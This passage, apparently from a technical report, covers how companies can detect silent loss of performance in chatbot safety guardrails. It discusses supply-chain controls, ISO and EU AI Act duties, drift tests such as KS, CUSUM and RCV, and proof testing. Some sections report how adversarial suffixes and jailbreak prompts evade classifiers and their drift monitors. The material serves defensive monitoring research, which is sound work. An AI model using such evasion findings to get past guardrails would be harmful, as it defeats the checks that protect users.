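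Each category of harm needs its own sample, so ten categories require 10,000 harmful prompts. Pooling the categories requires fewer prompts, but a loss in one category can then go unnoticed in the average, as it did with Shire and Kim's targeted updates.

### What data and supply-chain controls can catch

| Control | Silent changes it catches | Silent changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and range checks | Missing fields, impossible values, hidden states of the wrong length | Plausible values with a new meaning, a new backbone of the same width |
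| Dataset requirements and coverage | Languages, lengths or topics without test cases | Wrong labels, changes after the data collection |
| Provenance records | Data from an unapproved source, components built on a faulty batch | Errors in an approved source |
| Signed model files | A swapped, damaged or altered file | A worse version with a valid signature, changes in settings outside the file |
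| Supplier change notices | Updates that the supplier announces | Unannounced updates, effects that the supplier does not know about |
| Write protection for reference data | Overwritten test prompts, stored scores or thresholds | Reference data that are out of date or were always wrong |

A schema check tests whether an input has the expected fields, types and permitted values. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) includes such a check in its design for ships that refuel with hydrogen. An "input guard" checks the format, range and integrity of sensor data before a learned model uses them. Hydrogen can ignite at a concentration of 4% in air. If a faulty sensor reports 2% when the true value is 4%, the guard passes the reading because it has the right format and is well within the permitted range.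 The design therefore leaves deeper analysis of the data to a separate procedure at regular intervals.

A schema can also prohibit certain content in an input. A rule that rejects any record with a reasoning field before grading would have caught the simplest form of the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Dataset requirements specify which conditions the test data must include. Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. With six attributes, such as language, length and topic, and four values for each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. One common measure, *k*-projection coverage, considers only *k* attributes at a time. For *k* = 2, there are 15 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations each, or 240 in total. Each prompt covers 15 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen prompts can cover them all. But one prompt per combination shows only that the combination has been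 tested, and the tests can still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use this measure to decide what to collect next. They then check whether the component performs worse on the new cases, keep those that expose weaknesses, and repeat the process with other measures. They tried the method on a stop-sign detector and on software that finds railway tracks in images, and both performed worse on the extended test sets. This is partly because the method favours cases that lower the score. Such a test set is good for finding weaknesses, but the company needs a second, representative one to estimate how often the guardrail fails in ordinary use.

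Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested their hydrogen model on releases in an open-ended rectangular channel because they knew of no open data from inside a ship's tank room. The model's prediction errors approached the precision of the sensors, but a shipowner would still have to qualify it with data from the ship.

A provenance record lists where data came from, who changed them and which components depend on them. If a reviewer discovers that one batch of labels was wrong, they can use the record to find every threshold set using that batch. The text of a web page can change while its address stays the same, so the record for a retrieved page should also include a hash, a short string computed from the content that changes if even one character does.

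The supplier signs the hash of a model file with a secret key, and customers check the signature with a public one. A valid signature shows that the file came from the supplier unaltered, but it is no evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. For example, quantizing the KV cache changed models' refusals without changing any weights, so every signature would have remained valid. A company that uses a provider's model over the internet has no file to check. It can only request a dated version instead of the latest one, if the provider offers that choice.

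Change notices work only if they arrive early enough for testing and the old version remains available in the meantime. The company also has to tell the supplier what its probe depends on.

The company should keep the reference data in read-only storage and replace it only by a deliberate, recorded decision. Otherwise, an automatic job could replace the stored scores with those of the new backbone, and every later comparison would show no difference, even if the old and new backbones score differently.

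Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended several of these controls in *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from May 2025, including provenance tracking, hashes, digital signatures and access controls. The agencies list the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift as three areas of risk. Signatures and hashes address the first two much better than they address drift. None of the controls in the table would have prevented the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020, because the records came from the usual source in the usual format but described different patients.

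### AI outside a safety function that can still affect it

Before listing its dependencies, a company has to decide which learned components to include. The best-known guide is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which gives an example classification scheme but sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted an identical text. ISO and IEC wrote the report with electronic safety systems in plant, machinery and vehicles in mind, so the chatbot examples in the table are analogies.

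| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, with automated decisions | The guardrail |
| A2 | Part of that system, without automated decisions, such as diagnostics | A model that looks for anomalies in the guardrail's logs |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that labels the guardrail's training data |
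| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A model that suggests topics for testers |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The search model that selects documents |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control | A translation tool on a separate system |

Level C matters most for silent degradation, because it covers components that a team might update without thinking of safety. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act. The driving software in the emergency-braking experiment changed both the demand rate and which hazards the monitor had to handle.

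The second part of the scheme is a technology class. Developers can build and review Class I components with existing functional safety standards. They need additional methods for Class II, and no sufficient methods are known for Class III. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

TR 5469 contains no recognised set of requirements for Class III at levels A to C. At level D, ordinary risk-reduction concepts suffice for every class, and the component may even keep learning in operation. Developers therefore have a reason to claim level D for a large neural network, since moving it from C to D on paper removes most of the difficulty.

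The hydrogen system shows how debatable such a claim can be. It forecasts how leaking gas will spread, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues assign it to level D because the shutdown uses conventional logic and works independently of the forecast. This is a strong argument, since a wrong forecast can't block the shutdown. But the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as its example of level C. An operator who trusts a reassuring forecast might also act too late, so that the shutdown is needed more often. Level C seems the better fit. The forecast and the shutdown can also receive the same sensor readings, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

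André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticised both parts of the scheme while TR 5469 was still a draft, in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. They objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. A filter for swear words and one for bomb-making instructions would both be at level A1. They also objected that the classes depend on compliance with functional safety standards, which hardly address AI, and not on the technology's own features. An unchanged component could thus move to a better class because a committee published a new standard.

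A note in the published text describes factors such as transparency and the complexity of the environment as highly relevant to the classification, which partly answers the last objection. But the class definitions still refer to existing standards, so the main criticism stands. The chatbot company can use the usage levels to find dependencies, but not to decide how strict the tests should be.

A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project description, the first part is for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part contains guidance and the third contains examples. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on April 11, 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development in October.

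Since December 2024, carmakers have had a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800. Its August 2024 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), already had a separate clause on data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends applying its guidelines to any safety-critical component that contains an AI model, as a complement to the existing vehicle standards.

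### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) give these dates:

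| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None (new in 2026) | December 2, 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, for example in employment or critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

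Three articles of the AI Act correspond closely to qualification and its follow-up:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A guardrail that learns only from messages it has flagged, for example, never learns from those it missed.
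- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release, under a documented plan.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement covers only Chapter III. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a later chapter, so it is not postponed, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules in Chapter III that define a high-risk system apply.

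The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not count. White & Case adds that this exclusion does not apply automatically if a malfunction would create health or safety risks. A definition based on the provider's intention could still leave out components at level C, whose providers intended them for something else.

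An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so its filters may never fall under these articles. The new ban could affect it sooner if it generates images. The ban applies where such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals list refusal training, runtime guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards, which should demonstrably work. If a fine-tune silently weakened the refusals, an earlier test report would be poor evidence that they still work. The recitals do not set a schedule for retesting.

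The Omnibus removed machines from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Under the new rule, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones for monitoring after release and incident reporting. These must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions that their effect will depend on the details and notes that harmonised standards for AI in machinery do not exist yet.

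The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is less clear whether this phrase covers a network that stops learning before sale. Manufacturers must also identify the software and data that are critical for compliance, including ordinary software, and protect them from corruption. The machine must record changes to its software. From January 2027, these requirements will make several of the controls described above compulsory for machine builders, although recording a change does not test its effect.

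### The cost of testing every update

Suppose the chatbot company updates its backbone every month, one update in 20 halves the guardrail's true-positive rate, and the loss would otherwise go unnoticed for 60 days. In the million-prompt example, halving the rate lets through 375 more harmful prompts a day, so the average untested update would let through

0.05 × 375 × 60 ≈ 1,100 extra harmful prompts

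The one-in-20 frequency is an assumption, loosely based on the single failure of this kind among Shire and Kim's 18 cells. Even at a tenth of that frequency, running 6,000 stored prompts through a classifier costs little compared with the harm. Most of the expense is in labelling the prompts initially and investigating failures. An unchanged guardrail has about a 3% chance of failing each test, so with monthly updates the company should expect at least one false rejection in about one year out of three. A second test with fresh prompts can resolve most of those cases.

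The company can limit testing by matching the test to the change. It can run the exact comparisons for every release and measure the rates only when a comparison shows a difference or the weights change. It needs new labelled data when its users or documents change. Carmakers have no comparable way to limit testing when they update a driving controller.

If an update fixes a security hole or strengthens weak refusals, delaying it for a week of testing leaves users exposed in the meantime. The company may reasonably install it first, provided that it records the guardrail as unqualified and finishes the tests afterwards.

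The AI Act gives providers some incentive to plan changes in advance. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment do not. However, Cooley explains that under the transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market can stay on sale without the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. A manufacturer could therefore save money by postponing a useful update or describing a significant change as minor.

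## Detecting a change from unlabelled traffic

Tests before an update do not protect the chatbot company from changes that its users make without telling anyone, so it has to notice those changes in live traffic. The company has the text of every message, the guardrail's scores and the backbone's internal states, but no record of which passed messages were harmful. Such labels arrive late in some fields, and for the chatbot they may never arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

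Monitoring without labels means comparing current traffic with earlier traffic. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried several methods and got the best results by running statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier. These tests can show that the traffic has changed, but whether the guardrail now misses more harm depends on the kind of change.

### Three kinds of change

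Let *x* be a message and *y* its correct label, harmful or harmless. The probability of each combination can be split in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a given message is harmful, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes what harmful or harmless messages look like.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example | What unlabelled data reveal |
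|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of messages, *p*(*x*) | Which messages are harmful, *p*(*y* \| *x*) | The company launches in another country | The change in the mix, if it is large enough |
| Label shift | The share of harmful messages, *p*(*y*) | What each class looks like, *p*(*x* \| *y*) | More attackers use familiar wording | The new share, but only if each class really looks the same |
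| Concept shift | Which messages are harmful, *p*(*y* \| *x*) | Possibly the mix of messages | A product turns out to be dangerous | Nothing, if the mix stays the same |

Under label shift, the company can calculate the share of harmful messages from the share that the guardrail flags:

harmful share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) does the equivalent calculation for any number of classes. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) points out that estimating the new shares is infeasible without an assumption about the shift.

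In the million-prompt example, the assumption is wrong because the guardrail's true-positive rate had halved, which reduced daily flags from 10,740 to 10,365. If the company still assumes rates of 75% and 1%, the formula gives (0.010365 − 0.01) / 0.74, or about 0.05%. The company would conclude that harmful prompts had fallen from 1,000 a day to about 490, when there were still 1,000 and the guardrail was missing 625 of them.

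### A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on guardrail scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores without assuming that they follow a particular curve. The company stores the scores from a period when the guardrail worked well, called the reference window. It compares them with a current window, such as the latest 100 scores, which moves forward by one with every new message. For each window, *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

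*D* = max over *s* of |*F*current(*s*) − *F*reference(*s*)|

Textbook limits for *D* apply to a single comparison. If the company used a 5% limit on 20 separate windows, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sliding windows overlap, so that formula doesn't apply to them. Leong therefore set the limit by simulation. He ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest *D* in each stream, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values. With a window of 100 and a reference of 500 scores, the limit was 0.187.

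If all the scores of the bell-curve guardrail from the first section fall by one point, the share at or below −0.5 rises from 31% to 69%, a full gap of 0.38. The measured gap grows towards this value as new scores replace old ones in the window. With a limit of 0.19, such a test would raise an alarm after about 50 prompts. The table does not account for chance variation, which can make an alarm come earlier or later.

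| Change | True-positive rate | Full gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fall by one point | 75% → 37% | 0.38 | about 50 prompts |
| The harmful share rises from 0.1% to 30% | Unchanged | 0.26 | about 73 prompts |
| Only harmful prompts' scores fall by one point | 75% → 37% | 0.0004 | No alarm caused by the change |

Suppose this limit gives a 3% chance of a false alarm in every 500 prompts. The chatbot's million prompts a day contain 2,000 such stretches, so the company would get about 60 false alarms a day. If it tested a random sample of 500 prompts a day, it would get about one a month. The delay of 50 prompts would then be 2.4 hours instead of a few seconds, but having fewer false alarms is probably worth the longer delay.

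No choice of limit makes the test work for the last row of the table. With a very large reference, a single comparison at the 5% level needs a gap of about 1.36/√*n* for a window of *n* prompts. To detect a gap of 0.00038, the window would have to contain about 12.6 million prompts, or nearly 13 days of traffic, and the harmless traffic would have to stay perfectly steady throughout. In practice, harmless traffic would vary by much more than this gap. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in operation.

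The company can detect a change more easily by monitoring traffic where harm is more common. If 10% of the prompts on some topic are harmful, the same loss produces a gap of 0.038, and about 1,300 prompts are enough for a single comparison. Xin and colleagues follow this idea in DriftGuard, which has separate monitors for overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty and its predicted toxicity. A fifth monitor, for missed toxic comments, used the correct labels in their experiments. They suggest that a live system could replace those labels with late reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words.

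### Cumulative sums and bets

A sliding window discards old scores, so a small change that lasts for weeks may never produce a large enough gap. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps adding up the evidence. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the newest score exceeds the reference average, then

new sum = max(0, old sum + *z* − *k*)

The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit *h*. Subtracting *k* makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing has changed. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, an increase of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per prompt on average, so the alarm sounds after about ten prompts. A second sum with −*z* in place of *z* detects falling scores. A related method, EWMA, uses a moving average that gives older scores less weight.

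Leong compared these methods in a simulation where a fixed share of the traffic came from a different, higher-scoring group of prompts.

| Test | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a share of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts, with 55% of streams detected |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

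The simulation drew the shifted scores from a bell curve cut off at the ends. It also started every test exactly when the change began, which a real monitor can't do. CUSUM detected a 4% share of harmful prompts, which is still 40 times the chatbot's usual share.

CUSUM limits also depend on how long the company intends to monitor. Betting tests avoid this. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it after every score *s* by

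1 + λ × (*s* − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the average reference score and λ is a stake chosen before the score arrives. As long as the average score stays at μ₀, the game is fair and wealth does not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α = 5%, the company can check after every message for as long as it likes and raise an alarm when wealth reaches 20. If μ₀ is 0.05 and λ is 2, a score of 0 multiplies wealth by 0.9, and a score of 0.95 multiplies it by 2.8. Three scores of 0.95 in a row are enough for an alarm, since 2.8³ is about 22.

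This guarantee requires the true average, but the company only has an estimate. When Leong simulated streams of 500 prompts, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with a known average and up to 4.5% with one estimated from 500 scores. The betting test was also slower than the KS test, taking 35.7 prompts on average to detect a change, compared with 27.5, when both had the same reference scores. Leong withdrew an earlier claim that the betting test was better at detecting weak changes, because the KS test had a smaller reference in that comparison.

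Ville's inequality limits false alarms due to chance, but not those due to harmless changes in traffic, which any service will have over a year. Leong built a mixture of harmless prompts that included ordinary chat, program code and creative writing. A KS test calibrated on a single source of prompts had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on that source and 23.4% on the mixture. Recalibrating it on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. With CUSUM, one run had a false-alarm rate of nearly 100% and another showed almost no increase, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. A company should therefore calibrate whichever of these tests it uses on its own traffic.

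### Leong's 800 simulated shifts

Leong's main experiment tested the KS monitor on four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models trained to classify text, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with eight and nine billion parameters. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections. The experiment ran every combination of classifier and collection with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, for 800 runs in total. The table gives the average delay, measured in prompts.

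| Shifted prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish (Singapore English) | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long harmless wrappers | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreak prompts | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Adversarial suffixes are strings of characters that an attacker's program optimises to lower a classifier's score. They took longest to detect with DeBERTa but were among the fastest to detect with the two language models, so a company can't infer the detection delay for its own guardrail from tests on another.

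The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted as detections only the 694 runs (86.8%) in which the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A 97th percentile from only 50 streams depends on the two or three largest values, which may explain part of this spread.

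The 86.8% is not the chance of noticing that a guardrail has got worse. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so the experiment resembles the second row of the bell-curve table, where a surge of harmful prompts triggers the alarm although the guardrail works as before. Leong states this limitation. An alarm is also weak evidence of harm. The program cut every text after 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long-wrapper prompts the classifiers received only the harmless wrapper, yet the monitor still raised alarms.

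In a smaller test that came closer to the failure that matters, Leong took 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa and streamed them through the same monitor. DeBERTa scored most of them near 0.01, much like the harmless reference prompts. Because more effective attacks produced more normal scores, its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

Comparing two classifiers can reveal some of these attacks. Leong collected 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa passed. Llama Guard 3 gave 37 of them very different scores from DeBERTa's, and Text-Moderation did for 46. With random suffixes of the same length, Llama Guard 3's scores were very different for only 6, so gibberish alone does not explain the result. This method fails if both classifiers make the same mistake. In a separate test on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, an attacker with access to both models' weights got 6 of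 13 prompts past both.

### Why abstention often failed to restore coverage

After an alarm, a guardrail could withhold its verdict on messages that it can no longer classify reliably. Leong tried to do this with conformal prediction:

1. Take 300 calibration prompts with known labels and compute an error score for each, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label.
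2. Find the limit *q* that about 90% of these error scores do not exceed.
3. For a new prompt, compute the error score that each possible label would have, and keep the labels whose score is at most *q*.
4. Use the verdict if exactly one label remains, and abstain otherwise.

Coverage is the share of prompts whose correct label remains after step 3. It is at least 90% on average if new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, but it can fall sharply after a shift. The standard remedy for a covariate shift is to give each calibration prompt the weight

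*w*(*x*) = *p*new(*x*) / *p*old(*x*)

so that prompts resembling the new traffic count for more. Nobody knows these probabilities, so Leong trained another classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their internal states and used its odds as the weights, limited to between 0.1 and 10.

Each internal state contains 768 to 4,096 numbers, but there were only a few hundred prompts. With so many numbers, a classifier can separate almost any two small groups. For three of the four guardrails, it separated the old prompts from the new ones perfectly and gave every calibration prompt the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have almost no effect on *q*. The table shows the result for paraphrased prompts.

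| Guardrail | Coverage before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, made the collapse look like a success. It is calculated as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² and estimates how many calibration prompts still contribute after weighting. It was 300 out of 300, because equal weights always give the maximum.

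Compressing the internal states to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again.

These gains may be less useful than they look. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the experiment was not a pure covariate shift. Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how a guardrail scores harmful ones. A higher *q* also raises coverage by keeping both labels more often, and a system that always kept both would have 100% coverage but never give a verdict. Leong did not measure how often the guardrails abstained.

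### Estimating whether a verdict is correct

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (RCV; Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) monitors the estimated chance that a guardrail's verdict is wrong, rather than the guardrail's score. A verdict is wrong if it conflicts with the deploying company's written policy. RCV trains two probes on the guardrail's internal states. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, meaning the guardrail missed something harmful. The other estimates the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong, meaning the guardrail blocked something harmless.

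RCV needs no labels during monitoring, but it needs many beforehand to train the probes and calibrate their estimates. GPT-5-Nano labelled 28,130 prompt-answer pairs from two public datasets by applying the written policy. It agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% of one and 93% of the other. RCV also requires access to the guardrail's internal states, so a company that uses a provider's moderation service can't apply it.

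RCV reverses a guardrail's verdict if the estimated chance that the verdict is correct is below 50%. Across three guardrails and two datasets, RCV caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the guardrails had passed. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, it caught 70%, but the share of harmless items blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. A version that used only the guardrail's score caught 22%. Many missed items have confident "safe" scores, so the score alone contains little evidence of the mistake.

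To detect drift, RCV counts verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct falls below 50% or 95%, and adds up the evidence that these counts have increased, much like CUSUM. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten harm categories they had left out of the probes' training. Each stream started with 2,000 ordinary items. The share from the new category then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items.

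| Monitor | Changes detected | Median share of the new category at the alarm | False alarms on unchanged streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on the guardrail's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The median RCV alarm came after about 420 items from the new category, and the median KS alarm after about 570. RCV's lead is small, and it had 14 false alarms while the KS test had none. Both were set to allow at most a 30% chance of a false alarm per stream, but the KS test was much more conservative in practice. With equal false-alarm rates, RCV's lead might shrink or disappear. The experiment is therefore better evidence for RCV as a way to correct verdicts than as a drift alarm. The 90 unchanged streams also reused the same material, so they provide less information about the false-alarm rate than 90 independent streams would.

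The average of RCV's estimates equals the true error rate only if the probes are calibrated for current traffic. If the guardrail passes 10,000 items and the "safe" probe assigns them an average error probability of 2%, the estimate is 200 harmful items, which is about right if the probe is calibrated. If a new kind of harm arrives and the probe assigns it the same 2%, the estimate for 10,000 passed items is still 200, however many of them are harmful.

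Sandoval and Topcu saw a possible case of this when they introduced several categories in succession, updating the reference traffic after each repair. Two later categories, fraud and material harm, raised no alarm. By then, new categories made up 54% of one reference and 43% of the other, and adding another hardly changed the counts. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any items, so Sandoval and Topcu could not confirm that these changes were harmless.

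### Why accuracy cannot be read off unlabelled data

Several methods go further and estimate the classifier's accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). If a classifier is 90% accurate on labelled data, ATC finds the confidence level below which 10% of those items fall. If 15% of new items fall below that level, ATC estimates an accuracy of 85%. In the paper's experiments, mostly with images, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

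Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every shift. If nothing is known about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one *p*(*y* | *x*) for that new data.

Suppose a guardrail flags 200 of 1,000 messages. Labels show that 120 of the flagged messages are harmful, as are 80 of the 800 it passed. A month later, it flags 300 of 1,000 new messages, and nobody has labelled any of the 1,000.

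| Assumption about the shift | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: 60% of flagged and 10% of passed messages are still harmful | 250 | 180 | 70 | 120 |
| Label shift: the guardrail still catches 60% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60 |

Both rows fit the unlabelled data exactly, yet one has more than twice as many missed messages as the other. Another million messages would make the estimate of the flagged share more precise but would not show which row is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets, which are the sets of remaining labels in Leong's abstention method. It also explains that this does not contradict the guarantees others have proved for covariate or label shift,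 because those guarantees rule out one of the rows in advance.

A learned estimate of the errors still depends on an assumption. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to pick out the items on which the first is most likely to be wrong, and raises an alarm when such items become more common. The second model only has to rank items roughly correctly, which is easier than predicting the size of each error. But the method assumes that the ranking still holds after a shift, which nobody can confirm without labels.

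ATC depends on confidence staying informative, but a classifier can become less accurate while remaining confident, as in Sahoo and colleagues' simulation. When Sandoval and Topcu adapted ATC for continuous monitoring, it also raised false alarms on all 90 unchanged streams, because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the calibration data to 7.3% afterwards.

Accuracy can fall even when the inputs do not change. Suppose that 500 of the chatbot's daily prompts ask how much of a popular slimming product to take. The guardrail passes them all, correctly, since the product is believed to be safe. Then doctors discover that the usual dose damages the liver. The next day's prompts are identical, but answering those 500 is now harmful. The number of harmful prompts rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the guardrail still catches 750, and its true-positive rate falls from 75% to 50%. Every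 score and internal state is unchanged, so the KS test, CUSUM, RCV and ATC give the same results as the day before.

Solozobov reproduced this situation with records of 1.37 million loans. Changing the labels but not the applicants' data left all the monitoring figures exactly the same in every period, because none of them is calculated from the labels. The chatbot company would have to learn about the slimming product from a doctor, a regulator or the news.

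## Testing the safety function with known cases

The chatbot company can't tell from unlabelled traffic how many harmful messages its guardrail misses, but it can test the guardrail on messages whose correct labels it already knows. Engineers in process plants run a similar periodic check, called a proof test, when they close a shutdown valve on purpose to see whether it moves. In the company's version, a program regularly sends stored harmful and harmless prompts through the live system and counts how many of each the guardrail flags.

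Qualification uses similar prompts before a planned change. A proof test repeats the measurement afterwards, so it can also reveal changes that nobody planned or announced. The test prompts should take the same route as a user's message, through the template, the document search and the code that acts on the guardrail's verdict. A test that calls the guardrail directly will not detect that a programmer has deleted the check that holds an answer back, or that a token limit leaves most harmful prompts unscored.

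### How long a hidden failure lasts

Suppose damaging changes occur at random at a constant rate λ, and a test every *T* reveals any damage, which someone then repairs at once. The probability that the function has failed by time *t* after the last test is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*, if λ*t* is small

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), average this probability over the interval between two tests:

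average unavailability = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *F*(*t*) d*t* ≈ (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

A failure occurs in a given interval with a probability of about λ*T*. On average, it begins halfway through the interval, so it lasts for *T*/2 before the test reveals it.

The table applies this to a guardrail that has one damaging change a year on average. The assumptions are that four out of five of these changes come with an update, and that each change halves the true-positive rate, which lets through 375 more harmful prompts a day in the million-prompt example.

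| When the company tests | Share of time with a hidden failure | Days a year | Extra harmful prompts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 12.5% | 46 | about 17,000 |
| Every week | 1.0% | 3.5 | about 1,300 |
| Before each update only, averaged over three years | 25% | about 90 | about 34,000 |
| Before each update and every week | 0.2% | 0.7 | about 260 |

Testing only before updates does worse here than quarterly testing, even though it stops 80% of the damaging changes before they reach users. The other 20% do not come with updates, so this testing never detects them. If all damage came with updates, testing before each one would be enough.

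The approximation λ*T*/2 overstates the share for longer intervals. The exact share is 11.5% with quarterly tests and 37% with yearly tests, where the approximation gives 50%. (The three-year figure in the table is exact.) Assuming a constant rate is a cruder simplification, since updates concentrate the risk on a few known dates. A repair time of *R* also adds about λ*R* to the share. If the company takes a week to fix the guardrail and keeps the chatbot running meanwhile, this adds 1.9 percentage points, twice the share that remains with weekly testing.

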